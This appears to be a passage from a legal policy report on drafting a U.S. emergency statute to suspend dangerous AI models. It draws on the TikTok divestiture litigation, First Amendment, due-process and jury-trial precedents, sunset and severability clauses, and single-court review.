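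Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He had "serious reservations" about calling the law content neutral, and he was glad the Court had not endorsed the government's worry about manipulation, because "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He accepted the law because the concern about data was compelling in its own right and because officials had spent years exploring alternatives. The Court decided the case only a week after oral argument, and it warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

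TikTok also raised two objections to being named in a statute. The first was that the law was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit assumed that this protection covers companies. To decide whether the law counted as punishment, the court compared it with historical punishments, asked whether it served another purpose, and looked for evidence that Congress had meant to punish. The law passed all three tests. It required a sale instead of confiscating anything, TikTok could return to the market at any time by completing a sale, and the aim was to remove a future risk. Stray hostile remarks by members of Congress were not enough to show that Congress meant to punish TikTok.

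The equal-protection claim failed for similar reasons. A legislature may single out one company if the different treatment serves a suitable public interest. TikTok relied on a 1988 case in which the same court struck down a provision that hit a single media owner "with the precision of a laser beam". The government could barely explain that provision, but in TikTok's case it could point to risks specific to the company. The judges also noted that the negotiations had given TikTok more of a hearing than a company would get under the law's general procedure. The Supreme Court took up only the free-speech question, so these rulings stand.

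### Writing the record in advance

The drafter of an AI emergency statute can copy several of these features, starting with the purpose. All nine justices were persuaded by the finding about data, while the finding about manipulated content persuaded the lower court but worried Gorsuch. A finding that a model can break into industrial control systems is therefore much safer than a finding that it spreads dangerous ideas or misinformation. If some members of Congress want both findings in the statute, they should at least compile enough evidence of the threat to control systems to support the whole law, because a court may ask whether Congress would have passed it for that reason alone.

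Congress does not have to make formal findings. TikTok argued that a law aimed at one company requires them, but the D.C. Circuit rejected this because Congress need not compile the kind of record that an agency does. That ruling is of limited help to an AI emergency statute, because Congress itself decided that TikTok had to be sold or banned, whereas an agency would decide, perhaps in an afternoon, that a particular AI model must stop. Courts do expect a record from agencies, so the statute should require a short written finding with each order, covering the danger, the evidence for it and the reason for choosing that measure.

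That finding should be as public as possible. The government filed classified evidence in the TikTok case, and both courts decided without relying on it. Gorsuch thought secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns, though he suggested that Congress might devise a fair way to handle it. If an agency's whole case is secret, a judge could be unwilling to use any of it. Publishing an unclassified summary and letting the company's security-cleared lawyers see the details would reduce that risk.

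A statute is also easier to defend if it defines a general category of models, whether or not it names a company. The D.C. Circuit said Congress could have dealt with TikTok alone, but it considered the law's general procedure for other apps further evidence of good faith. That procedure excludes apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews, and the challengers argued that this exclusion made the law content based. The Supreme Court did not decide the question because the exclusion did not apply to the clause naming TikTok. A court could not avoid the question on that ground if an AI statute had only a general category, so an exemption for models used in journalism, for example, would be riskier than one based on computing power or tested abilities.

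Congress has little reason to name a developer in an AI statute. Several companies have models of similar ability, so none stands out the way TikTok did because of its ownership. Naming a developer that was already fighting the administration in court would also give that developer its best evidence of an intent to punish.

The company also needs a way to end the restriction, as ByteDance had when it could sell TikTok. Under the sample order, the developer can only wait 30 days, although a working filter may be all the government needs. A better order would state what the developer has to show, such as a specified test result, and would end as soon as the agency confirmed it. This would support the argument that the order is no broader than necessary and make the order look less like punishment.

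The hardest feature of the TikTok law to copy is the search for narrower measures, because nobody can negotiate for two years during an emergency. Congress can do part of the work beforehand by holding hearings on what filters, customer cut-offs and slower service can achieve. The agency could then explain in a paragraph why those measures would fail in the emergency it faces. This explanation matters even under intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's buffer zones around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously considered milder measures that had worked elsewhere. The Court later distinguished the TikTok law from the Massachusetts law.

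The TikTok rulings are weaker support for an AI emergency statute than their outcome suggests. TikTok had offered the government a limited "kill switch" as a milder alternative to a forced sale. The D.C. Circuit doubted that it was milder in the relevant sense, because involving officials in the daily operation of a major communications platform "would raise its own set of First Amendment questions". The court did not have to answer those questions, but an AI emergency statute gives officials roughly the power that the court contrasted unfavorably with a sale.

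### Whether stopping a model restricts speech

How much of this applies to AI depends on whether a model or its output counts as protected speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) divides the question into parts. Mark and Scher both work at AI-safety organizations and want restrictions on dangerous models that would hold up in court.

They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write them in readable code, discuss them and teach them. The main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that he needed a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A trial court and then the Ninth Circuit agreed with him that source code can be expression, though the decision does not bind other courts. An order to stop serving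 a model would not restrict such code, so the issue would arise only if the agency also tried to prevent publication of the methods.

Mark and Scher argue that weights are different because people do not read them or use them to communicate with each other. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which the Ninth Circuit did not extend its ruling. On this view, an order to preserve weights would raise hardly any free-speech issue.

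Courts will probably protect much of a model's output, but as the speech of the person using the model, such as someone writing a pamphlet with a chatbot, and not of the model itself. Readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, whatever rights the foreign writers had. The law professor Eugene Volokh relies on that line of cases to argue that AI output is protected speech, while Peter Salib, also a law professor, argues that it is not. The question is still open. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide.

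A developer's best answer to Mark and Scher is that their division into parts is artificial. The elevator shaft and facade of a skyscraper, Mark and Scher's own comparison, do different jobs, but a language model's function is to produce expression. The developer also chooses what the model will discuss and in what tone, and these choices resemble the choices about content that the Supreme Court protected for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The developer might win even if the weights are not speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on large users of paper and ink, neither of which is speech, because the tax fell on newspapers. Shutting down a model similarly burdens the expression of the millions of people who use it to write, whether or not the weights are speech.

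This last argument is stronger than the claim that weights are speech, and is close to what the Supreme Court assumed for TikTok's users. The government's best reply is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let officials close a bookstore because customers used it for prostitution. The closure had nothing to do with the books, so the First Amendment did not apply. An order to stop a model that is copying itself to other servers fits that case fairly well. The D.C. Circuit refused to apply *Arcara* to TikTok because Congress had singled out one company engaged in expression, and a law covering only large language models could face the same objection.

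Much therefore depends on the danger the agency identifies. If it finds that the model provides instructions for attacking a power grid, a court could well call the order content based, because the agency is objecting to information. In its TikTok opinion, the Supreme Court cited the law at issue in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as an example of one that regulates speech by its function or purpose. That law banned material support for terrorist groups, including training in peaceful dispute resolution. If the agency finds instead that the model itself breaks into the grid's computers when a user gives it the tools, the order is closer to regulating conduct. A statute should allow both findings, and the agency should rely on the second when it has the evidence.

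An order based on information could still survive. The Court upheld the ban in *Humanitarian Law Project* without requiring proof that either group planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think help with biological weapons would be comparable. They are less confident about loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative. They also point out that courts have repeatedly upheld limits on what software does, including limits on programs that break copy protection, even when the code was partly expressive.

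The developer may add that the order is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. To ban publication directly, the government has to show something like "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 that it almost never meets. A rare exception was *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar material. Courts are more lenient with licensing systems if they have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government bears the burden of proof.

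Mark and Scher conclude that requiring approval before a model's release would probably be lawful, while an outright moratorium would come riskily close to a ban on publication. A temporary order against one model falls between the two. It would leave the developer and its customers free to say whatever they like with other tools, unlike the order the government sought against *The New York Times*. Still, the safeguards for licensing add little burden and overlap with what due process already requires, so a cautious Congress would include all of them.

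### When the hearing can come afterwards

A company can claim due process only if the order affects its liberty or property. Mark and Scher consider this a small problem for a licensing system but advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose model is already on sale, with customers under contract, has a much better claim than one still waiting for permission.

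Courts have long let officials act first in an emergency and hear the owner later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors ordered a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, so that they could destroy it. The company argued that there was time for a hearing because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that the legislature could decide that spoiled food should be destroyed at once, and that the owner could sue afterwards and make the inspectors prove the food had been bad.

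That later lawsuit was the company's protection, but an AI developer could not count on an equivalent. Suing federal officials personally for damages has become very difficult, and the government remains immune from suit over many discretionary decisions. An AI statute should therefore provide its own hearing after the order.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is a closer model. Congress had required federal inspectors to halt a coal mine immediately if a violation threatened public safety or significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, then go to court. The order lapsed after 30 days unless the government held an informal hearing at or near the mine. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure because the criteria for a shutdown were specific enough to limit mistakes. It did so despite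 evidence that inspectors had sometimes been wrong, since any emergency program will produce some errors.

How soon the government must hold the hearing depends on the case. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), bank regulators had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him. The statute gave them 30 days to hold a hearing once he asked for one and another 60 days to decide. The Court unanimously accepted this delay of up to 90 days after weighing the harm it did to him, the government's reasons for it and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. It gave considerable weight to the indictment, because an independent body had already found probable cause. The government needs "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted" before it can postpone the hearing.

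An agency that copied the 90 days from *Mallen* into an AI statute would probably lose, because a decision has to be able to arrive while it is still useful. The sample order lasts only 30 days, so the developer would serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on its objections. The same problem arose in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), about a harness-racing trainer suspended for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court held that New York could suspend him without a prior hearing but had violated due process because its law set no date for a hearing and then gave the racing board up to 30 days to decide.

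For the sample order, that suggests a hearing within about a week and a decision a few days later. These periods are a guess based on the cases, and a court might accept somewhat longer ones if the evidence were unusually technical. The company should get the written grounds with the order. No grand jury reviews the evidence about an AI model, but Congress could provide a similar check by requiring a second official or an outside testing body to confirm the evidence before the agency signs the order, or within 48 hours afterward if there is no time to do so first.

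The individual powers also call for different procedures. If the order is to preserve weights, the hearing can come afterward. *North American Cold Storage* allowed officials to destroy property before a hearing, but that property was rotten poultry, which is worth far less than a model's weights. The statute should require a hearing before deletion unless suspension plainly cannot contain the danger.

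### Fines and the right to a jury

An order needs some penalty behind it, and the obvious design is to let the agency fine companies that disobey. The Seventh Amendment makes this harder, because it preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court ruled against in-house fines for securities fraud, mainly because of the nature of the remedy. Fines are meant to punish, and historically courts with juries imposed monetary punishments. The Court recognizes an exception for "public rights", such as immigration and tax collection, but it has never fully defined the exception and has said that judges should apply it with care.

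Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that more than 200 statutes might be in doubt. An early test came from the Federal Communications Commission, which fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million in 2024. The commission had found that the major phone companies failed to protect customers' location data, which they had sold to other businesses through intermediaries. AT&T and Verizon paid the fines and then challenged them in appeals courts. The Fifth Circuit ruled for AT&T, while the Second Circuit ruled against Verizon.

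The U.S. Supreme Court settled the conflict in the commission's favor, eight to one, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (June 4, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the companies had never been obliged to pay. The commission cannot seize assets to collect its fines, unpaid fines accrue no interest, and the commission may not hold them against a company in its other proceedings. If a company does not pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the whole case to a jury as if the commission had found no facts. In *Jarkesy*, by contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission could garnish wages, and no jury reviewed whether the person had broken the law.

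The companies argued that this gave them an unfair choice between paying and living with a damaged reputation until a trial that might never come. The Court disagreed because criminal defendants face harsher choices when deciding whether to plead guilty. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), he agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment. He wanted to refund the money because the companies had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

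An AI agency can therefore investigate a violation, hold its own proceeding and announce a fine, as long as it cannot collect the fine until a jury has decided the facts afresh. The Congressional Research Service advises that such a statute should not charge interest or penalties for nonpayment, or let the agency use the unpaid fine against the company in other matters. Refusing a developer a license because of an unpaid fine would go against the last part of that advice. Congress could also let the accused company move the case to federal court at the start, so that a company that stayed before the agency would be choosing to give up a jury. The FCC ruling gives that design some support but does not directly approve it.

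Jury trials make fines slow. A developer that ignores the sample order might not face a jury for years, which is little use if the danger is a matter of days. The order itself can still bind immediately, because the jury right concerns claims for money. The statute should let the government enforce it quickly by asking a judge for an injunction. Injunctions come from the courts of equity, which historically sat without juries, and a company that defies one can be held in contempt of court. The statute should also say who may seek the injunction, since many agencies depend on the Justice Department to sue for them and the department may have other priorities.

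The TikTok law already works without agency fines. The attorney general investigates and then sues in a district court, where the penalty for app stores and hosting companies can reach $5,000 for each American user. Penalties that large invite the objection from *Ex parte Young* that nobody would dare to test the order in court. An AI statute could use the same procedure with a much lower figure, which would weaken the objection. Congress could weaken it further by suspending the daily penalties while a company that has obeyed the order challenges it.

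## Expiry dates, renewal and fallback clauses

A developer that obeys an emergency order while it sues needs to know when the order will end. An AI emergency statute can set three end dates. In a hypothetical statute, an order lasts 30 days, the declared emergency that permits it lasts 90 days, and the statute itself expires after five years.

When the sample order expires, the developer may serve its model again, and its request for an injunction usually becomes moot. If the statute allows orders only during a declared emergency, the developer can argue that an order with ten days left loses its legal basis when the emergency ends. Once a sunset clause ends the whole statute, the agency can't issue new orders, and Congress needs to have specified what happens to existing ones. The sunset may also end a lawsuit over an expired order, because the developer can no longer claim that the agency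 might issue another.

### Why a time limit helps in court

In 1919, with Washington still crowded after the war, Congress passed a two-year law that let tenants there stay in their homes after their leases ended, at rents a commission could revise. The Supreme Court upheld it five to four in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a time limit may justify "a law that could not be upheld as a permanent change."

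The Court applied the same idea during the Depression in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). The Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, but Minnesota had given borrowers extra time to buy back foreclosed homes, until May 1935 at the latest. Another five-to-four majority upheld the law, partly because the relief was temporary, but also because the crisis was severe and the law protected lenders. The Blaisdells, for example, had to pay $40 a month while they stayed in their home. Later that year the Court struck down an Arkansas law that shielded insurance money from creditors with no time limit.

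Challengers can also argue that the emergency behind a temporary law has ended. Congress extended the Washington rent law twice, and in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) the owners of an apartment building argued that the housing emergency was over. Holmes agreed that a law that depends on an emergency can stop being valid when the emergency ends, whatever Congress has declared. He thought the law probably had no basis left by 1924. But the rent cut in dispute dated from 1922, so the Court sent the case back for evidence about conditions in that year. An AI developer could rely on *Chastleton* by showing that it had fixed the dangerous flaw before the agency renewed its order.

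These cases give the government only limited help. A time limit cannot supply a power that Congress never granted, and the temporary pandemic eviction ban and workplace vaccine rule both failed in court. *Block* and *Blaisdell* also concerned property and contracts, where courts now defer to legislatures anyway. Even a short restriction on speech is a serious injury, and the Court's leading opinion in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) treated even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable.

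*Chastleton* also has limits. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that courts often refuse to review a president's declaration of a national emergency because they treat it as a political question. Nearly 100 statutory powers require only that declaration, so a judge has no other condition to check. In the tariff litigation, the government argued that only an urgent threat could justify tariffs but that courts could not ask whether such a threat existed. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that one appeals judge replied, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?" The Supreme Court decided the case on the meaning of the statute and left open whether courts could review the threat.

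An AI statute can avoid the problem by making each order depend on facts about a particular model, such as whether it can still break into the computers that run a power grid, and by authorizing courts to review those facts. A general declaration of an "AI emergency" would add little and could make court review harder.

### Who has to act to keep the power going

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the executive can extend its own powers. Congress kept the right to end an emergency at any time by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

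*INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended that second check. The immigration statute in that case let the attorney general suspend a person's deportation and let either house of Congress cancel the suspension, as the House did for Jagdish Rai Chadha. The Supreme Court held that a vote changing someone's legal rights is legislation, so it has to pass both houses and go to the president. Congress then amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

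*Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (Brennan Center, 2026) lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared under the act by late June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that more than half were still in effect, and the Brennan Center's list suggests about 50. Eleven of those date from 2003 or earlier. The oldest began in November 1979 with the hostage crisis in Iran. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026).

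Congress has rarely interfered with national emergencies. It voted twice to end Trump's 2019 emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed both resolutions, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. The National Emergencies Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue, but it has almost never done so, according to The Preamble. In April 2023, Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency through a joint resolution that President Biden signed.

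A president can renew an emergency under the act with a one-page notice, so the annual expiry date does little to limit how long an emergency lasts. When Trump extended his national energy emergency in January 2026, Diamond writes, he gave no additional explanation.

Congress could reverse the default, so that a power ends unless Congress passes a new law. *Chadha* allows this because the end date is part of a statute that both houses passed and the president signed. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would end every national emergency after 30 days unless Congress extended it. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. In November 2026, the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver also called for short expiry periods and congressional approval, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*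 (2026).

This design suits a general emergency power better than a single AI order. Congress could be in recess or deadlocked on day 30 while the model was still dangerous. A vote on whether to keep one named developer offline would also give the developer a bill-of-attainder argument it would not have against an agency.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, leaves renewal to the executive but makes it harder. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days with a provisional order and then for 90 days with a final one. Each renewal could add up to 90 days and would need a new written finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed. The secretary also could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which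 could otherwise be a way around the limits on renewal.

The bill does not limit renewals, however, so a secretary could keep a model offline for years by making a new finding every 90 days. A stricter statute might allow two renewals and then require the government to persuade a judge that the danger continues. The agency could still act quickly at the start, but a long shutdown would need approval from outside the executive.

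### When a useful power lapses

Congress sometimes lets a power expire even though most of its members want to keep it. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program let the Department of Homeland Security inspect security at plants that hold dangerous chemicals. It expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but one senator's objection prevented a quick vote in the Senate, and the inspections stopped.

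A lapse can also lead the executive to use broader and vaguer laws. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six national emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", mostly because the export-control statute had expired or was about to. The Brennan Center lists the last of these as still in force, although Congress passed a permanent replacement for the statute in 2018. If an AI statute expired during a crisis, officials would probably turn to IEEPA or export controls, whose poor fit caused much of the trouble in June 2026.

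A statute with a sunset clause also needs a savings clause, which states what survives expiry. A general federal law preserves penalties that a company incurred before a temporary statute expired, unless that statute provides otherwise. But the general law does not clearly keep an order binding after expiry. If the AI statute expired on day 10 of the sample order, the developer could argue that it was free to restart the model on day 11.

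The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks, had a better arrangement for expiry. When it lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, its savings clause kept the protections in force for information companies had already shared, though not for anything they shared during the lapse.

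A savings clause for AI orders could read: "An order in force when this Act expires continues until its own end date, and the courts may still review and enforce it, but the Secretary may not renew it." Without the ban on renewal, the agency could keep using the expired power indefinitely. Drafters might make one exception and let a court extend a duty to preserve weights, since the parties may need them as evidence in a pending case.

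Renewals also need exact dates. The Brennan Center notes that one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018. A renewal in early January 2017 had moved the next deadline up to January 2018, but the next notice didn't come until March. If an agency made the same mistake with an AI order that carried daily fines, the developer would have a complete defense for every day of the gap.

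### A 30-day order and a 200-day lawsuit

Courts take much longer to decide a challenge than the 30 days the sample order lasts. In the TikTok case, the appeals court ruled about 213 days after the company filed its petition. Anthropic's petition against the Pentagon's supply-chain label took about 200 days. If the agency kept renewing the sample order, a decision on day 213 would come during the eighth order, and a decision on day 200 during the seventh. Without renewal, the order would have expired about six months before either decision.

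TikTok could wait for the Supreme Court's ruling because it came two days before the ban was due to take effect. An emergency order has to take effect before a court reviews it.

The periods in the FRONTIER Act are longer, but an order could still expire before a court ruled on it. Unless it claimed that the statute itself was unconstitutional, a developer could not sue until the secretary issued a final order, which might happen on day 45. If the case then took 200 days, the ruling would come on day 245, but the final order and one full renewal would have run out on day 225. The bill tells the courts to hurry, so they might well rule sooner, but they would have to take less than half the 200 days to rule before the first final order ended.

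A case that outlasts the order may become moot, meaning the court can no longer give the company anything useful and has to dismiss it. This happened to a challenge to Trump's 2017 order suspending entry from six mostly Muslim countries for 90 days. An appeals court ruled against the government, but the suspension expired before the Supreme Court heard the case. The justices declared the case moot and erased the appeals court's ruling. By then Trump had replaced the suspension with restrictions that had no end date.

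The exception to mootness for short disputes that are likely to recur goes back to *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC* (1911), where the Supreme Court described them as "capable of repetition, yet evading review". A 30-day order is easily short enough, since the Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) that even two years was too short to complete a challenge to a government contract.

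A company will find it harder to show that it will probably face another such order. In *Brach v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a challenge to California's pandemic school closures because it saw no real prospect that the state would close schools again. A developer would have a better case if the agency had threatened to act again, as Commerce did in June 2026 when it reserved the right to restore its controls on Anthropic's models.

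If an agency withdraws an order early to escape a ruling, the burden shifts to the government to show that it won't repeat the conduct. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List during his lawsuit and promised not to relist him based on what they then knew. A unanimous Supreme Court let his case continue because the promise did not rule out the same conduct in future. Courts are usually less suspicious when an order ends on its original date.

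Repeated renewals change how a court sees an expiry date. In June 2021, five Supreme Court justices left the pandemic eviction ban in place. Justice Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote even though he thought the ban unlawful, partly because it was due to end within weeks. It lapsed on July 31, the Centers for Disease Control issued a similar ban three days later, and the Court blocked the new ban in August. An AI agency that let an order lapse just before a hearing and then signed another would risk the same response. It would also give the developer evidence that the dispute was likely to recur.

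Repeated renewals can look suspect even when they are honest, as when a danger really lasts for seven months. To protect itself, the agency should record what it tested before each renewal and why the developer's fixes were not enough. Congress could provide that a pending lawsuit automatically covers any renewal of the same order, so that the developer need not file a new suit every month. Congress cannot order courts to decide moot cases, because the Constitution forbids it. But it can let the developer claim damages for an unlawful order, and courts can still decide that claim after the order has ended.

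### What survives if a court strikes one part

When judges find one clause of a statute unconstitutional, they decide whether to keep the rest by asking whether it can still work and whether Congress would have wanted it without the invalid clause. The modern Supreme Court strongly prefers to keep the rest. A severability clause, which states that the other provisions survive, makes that outcome more likely, although courts have not always treated such clauses as conclusive.

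Courts usually sever an invalid clause and keep the rest of the statute, which can leave a power in place without its safeguard. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the congressional veto but kept the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. Suppose an AI statute required a House committee's approval before the secretary renewed an order. That requirement would be unconstitutional under *Chadha*, and if a court severed it, the secretary could renew orders without anyone's approval. Congress should use a valid check instead. If it is unsure whether a check is valid, the statute should say that the power to renew ends if a court strikes the check down.

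A fallback clause goes further and supplies a replacement in case a court strikes down the main provision. In the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, Congress gave the comptroller general, the head of its auditing office, the final word on automatic spending cuts. Many members doubted that this was constitutional, so Congress added a second procedure, under which the cuts would take effect only if Congress passed them as a joint resolution and the president signed it. The Supreme Court struck down the main procedure in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because Congress could remove the comptroller general from office and so could not give that official executive power. The Court could have cured the problem by striking down the older law on removal instead, but it chose not to because Congress had already specified what should happen if the budget procedure failed. Within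 weeks, Congress used the fallback to approve $11.7 billion in cuts.

An AI statute could use the same technique for any provision its drafters think a court might strike down. If a court held that the agency could not impose fines, for example, the attorney general could seek them before a jury. If a court rejected the rule that only one court may hear challenges, ordinary trial courts could hear them under the same deadlines. The secretary could also include fallbacks in individual orders, stating that if a court finds a complete shutdown too broad, the developer must still cut off the customers named in an annex. A judge with doubts about the order would then have an alternative to suspending all of it.

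The FRONTIER Act lacks this kind of planning. The bill would require developers to publish safety information, submit to outside audits and report incidents, and it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in those three areas. It has no severability clause, and nothing in it makes the ban on state rules depend on the survival of the federal duties, so a court could strike down the duties and leave the ban in place.

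A court could plausibly strike down some of those duties. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, because the state was probably compelling speech. If a court blocked the federal disclosure rules but left the rest of the bill in force, developers would face neither federal disclosure rules nor new state ones. California and New York, which already have laws on frontier AI, could not replace the federal rules with their own.

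A judge might refuse to leave a ban on state rules in force with no federal rules behind it. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte describes the bill's purpose as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and the ban alone would not provide that standard. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a whole sports-betting statute because Congress would not have wanted the remaining provisions alone. But developers would emphasize the word "patchwork" and argue that Congress wanted to keep the states out even without federal rules. The Court's preference for preserving the rest of a statute when part of it falls would favor them.

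One sentence could let states regulate again if a court strikes down a federal duty: "If a court holds a federal duty in this Act invalid, the limits on state law in the same area have no effect while that ruling stands." An end date for the limits would be a cruder protection. The sponsors' broader June draft limited its preemption of state law to three years, as Roll Call (2026) reported, but the July bill dropped that limit.

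The start dates do not match either. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the ban on state rules would apply immediately, while the new market for outside audits would take years to develop. Large developers would also have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. Congress could avoid that gap by having each limit on state law take effect only when the matching federal duty does.

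## Sending challenges to a single appeals court

Congress can keep challenges to an emergency order from spreading across several trial courts and circuits by naming one court to hear them all. In section 3 of the TikTok law, it sent challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, rather than to a trial court first.

### The clauses of section 3

Subsection (a), as reprinted in TikTok's *Appendix to SCOTUS Application for Injunction* (2024), provides for a petition for review, a challenge that begins in an appeals court. The Hobbs Act of 1950, which governs petitions against several federal agencies, allows only a "party aggrieved" by an agency's order to file one. Section 3 has no such restriction, so anyone with standing may petition.

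A petition may challenge the law itself "or any action, finding, or determination" under it, so TikTok could sue before anyone enforced it. The provision would also cover a president's later decision that another app threatens national security, or that a sale of TikTok satisfies the law.

Subsection (b) gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over "any challenge" of either kind. This partly repeats subsection (a), but it prevents a plaintiff from filing an ordinary complaint in a trial court and arguing that a complaint is not a petition for review. Brian Firebaugh and seven other people who make TikTok videos used both labels in the title of their filing, *Petition for Review and Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024).

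Section 3 does not specify whether an app store sued by the attorney general for penalties in a district court could argue that the law is invalid. The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025). It held that the Hobbs Act does not stop a party in a trial court from disputing an agency's reading of a statute, even though the act gives appeals courts exclusive power to rule on the validity of agency orders. An AI statute should specify which defenses a company can still raise when the government sues it.

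Under subsection (c), a challenge to the law itself had to be filed within 165 days of enactment, and a challenge to an action, finding or determination must be filed within 90 days of it.

These deadlines could leave companies that the law does not name without a chance to challenge its general procedure. TikTok challenged that procedure, but the D.C. Circuit refused to consider the claim because no president had used the procedure against anyone. A company that a president first named in 2027 would face the objection that it was too late, since the 165 days ran out in October 2024. Its best reply would be that a timely petition against the president's determination can also challenge the law itself, but the text doesn't say so.

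A deadline for challenging the statute itself would be a bigger problem in an AI statute that named no company. Developers might have no standing until the first order, and the deadline could have passed years earlier. Courts would probably try to avoid that result, but the statute could prevent the dispute with one sentence: "A petition against an order may also challenge the validity of this Act."

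### From enactment to the Supreme Court in 268 days

President Biden signed the TikTok law on April 24, 2024. TikTok and ByteDance petitioned 13 days after the signing, and the eight creators petitioned 20 days after it. The next day, the court consolidated the two cases on its own initiative. BASED Politics, a nonprofit that makes free-market videos for young people, filed its *Petition for Review* 43 days after the signing, and the court added it to the others.

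In May the government and the challengers jointly asked for a schedule that would leave time to reach the Supreme Court before the ban began on January 19, 2025. The appeals court scheduled briefs between June and August and argument in September. It also ruled out separate motions to dismiss, so the government had to raise its objections about standing in the same brief as its other arguments.

The judges heard argument on September 16, day 145, while the period for challenging the law was still open. The deadline, day 165, fell on a Sunday, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. petitioned the next day, three weeks after the argument, according to the filing history in TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024). A drafter who wants one ruling for everyone should close the filing period before the court hears the case. A 45-day limit would have allowed all three petitions that the court decided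 together.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on December 6, day 226. Three days later TikTok and the users asked the same judges to suspend it while they appealed to the Supreme Court. The judges refused on December 13, stressing that the challengers wanted to block an act of Congress the court had just found constitutional, not just pause the court's own ruling. The challengers could not name a case in which a court had done that. Congress had also chosen a "firm 270-day clock" with a single possible extension.

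TikTok applied to the Supreme Court on December 16, asking only for a temporary halt. Two days later, the justices set the case for argument on January 10, according to coverage listed on SCOTUSblog's *Firebaugh v. Garland* page. *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (Stohr, 2025) reports that they scheduled the special session so they could rule on the law itself before the ban took effect. They upheld it on January 17, 268 days after its enactment.

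Section 3 explains only part of this speed, because it sets no deadline for the court. Much of the rest came from the delay Congress had built into the ban. The version of the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* that the House passed in March 2024 had the same 165-day filing limit, but its ban would have begun after 180 days. Had the final law kept that period, the ban on TikTok would have begun in October, about six weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The final law added 90 days, and the courts used nearly all of them.

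### What one court gains

Congress was avoiding a repeat of the litigation over the 2020 orders, when the government had to defend related policies in several courts at once and a loss in any one of them could be enough to stop a measure. Judges in Washington and Pennsylvania separately blocked the restrictions on TikTok, and users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat won an injunction in California against a parallel order. Meanwhile, Courthouse News reported, TikTok also petitioned the D.C. Circuit against a different order, which required ByteDance to sell its American business.

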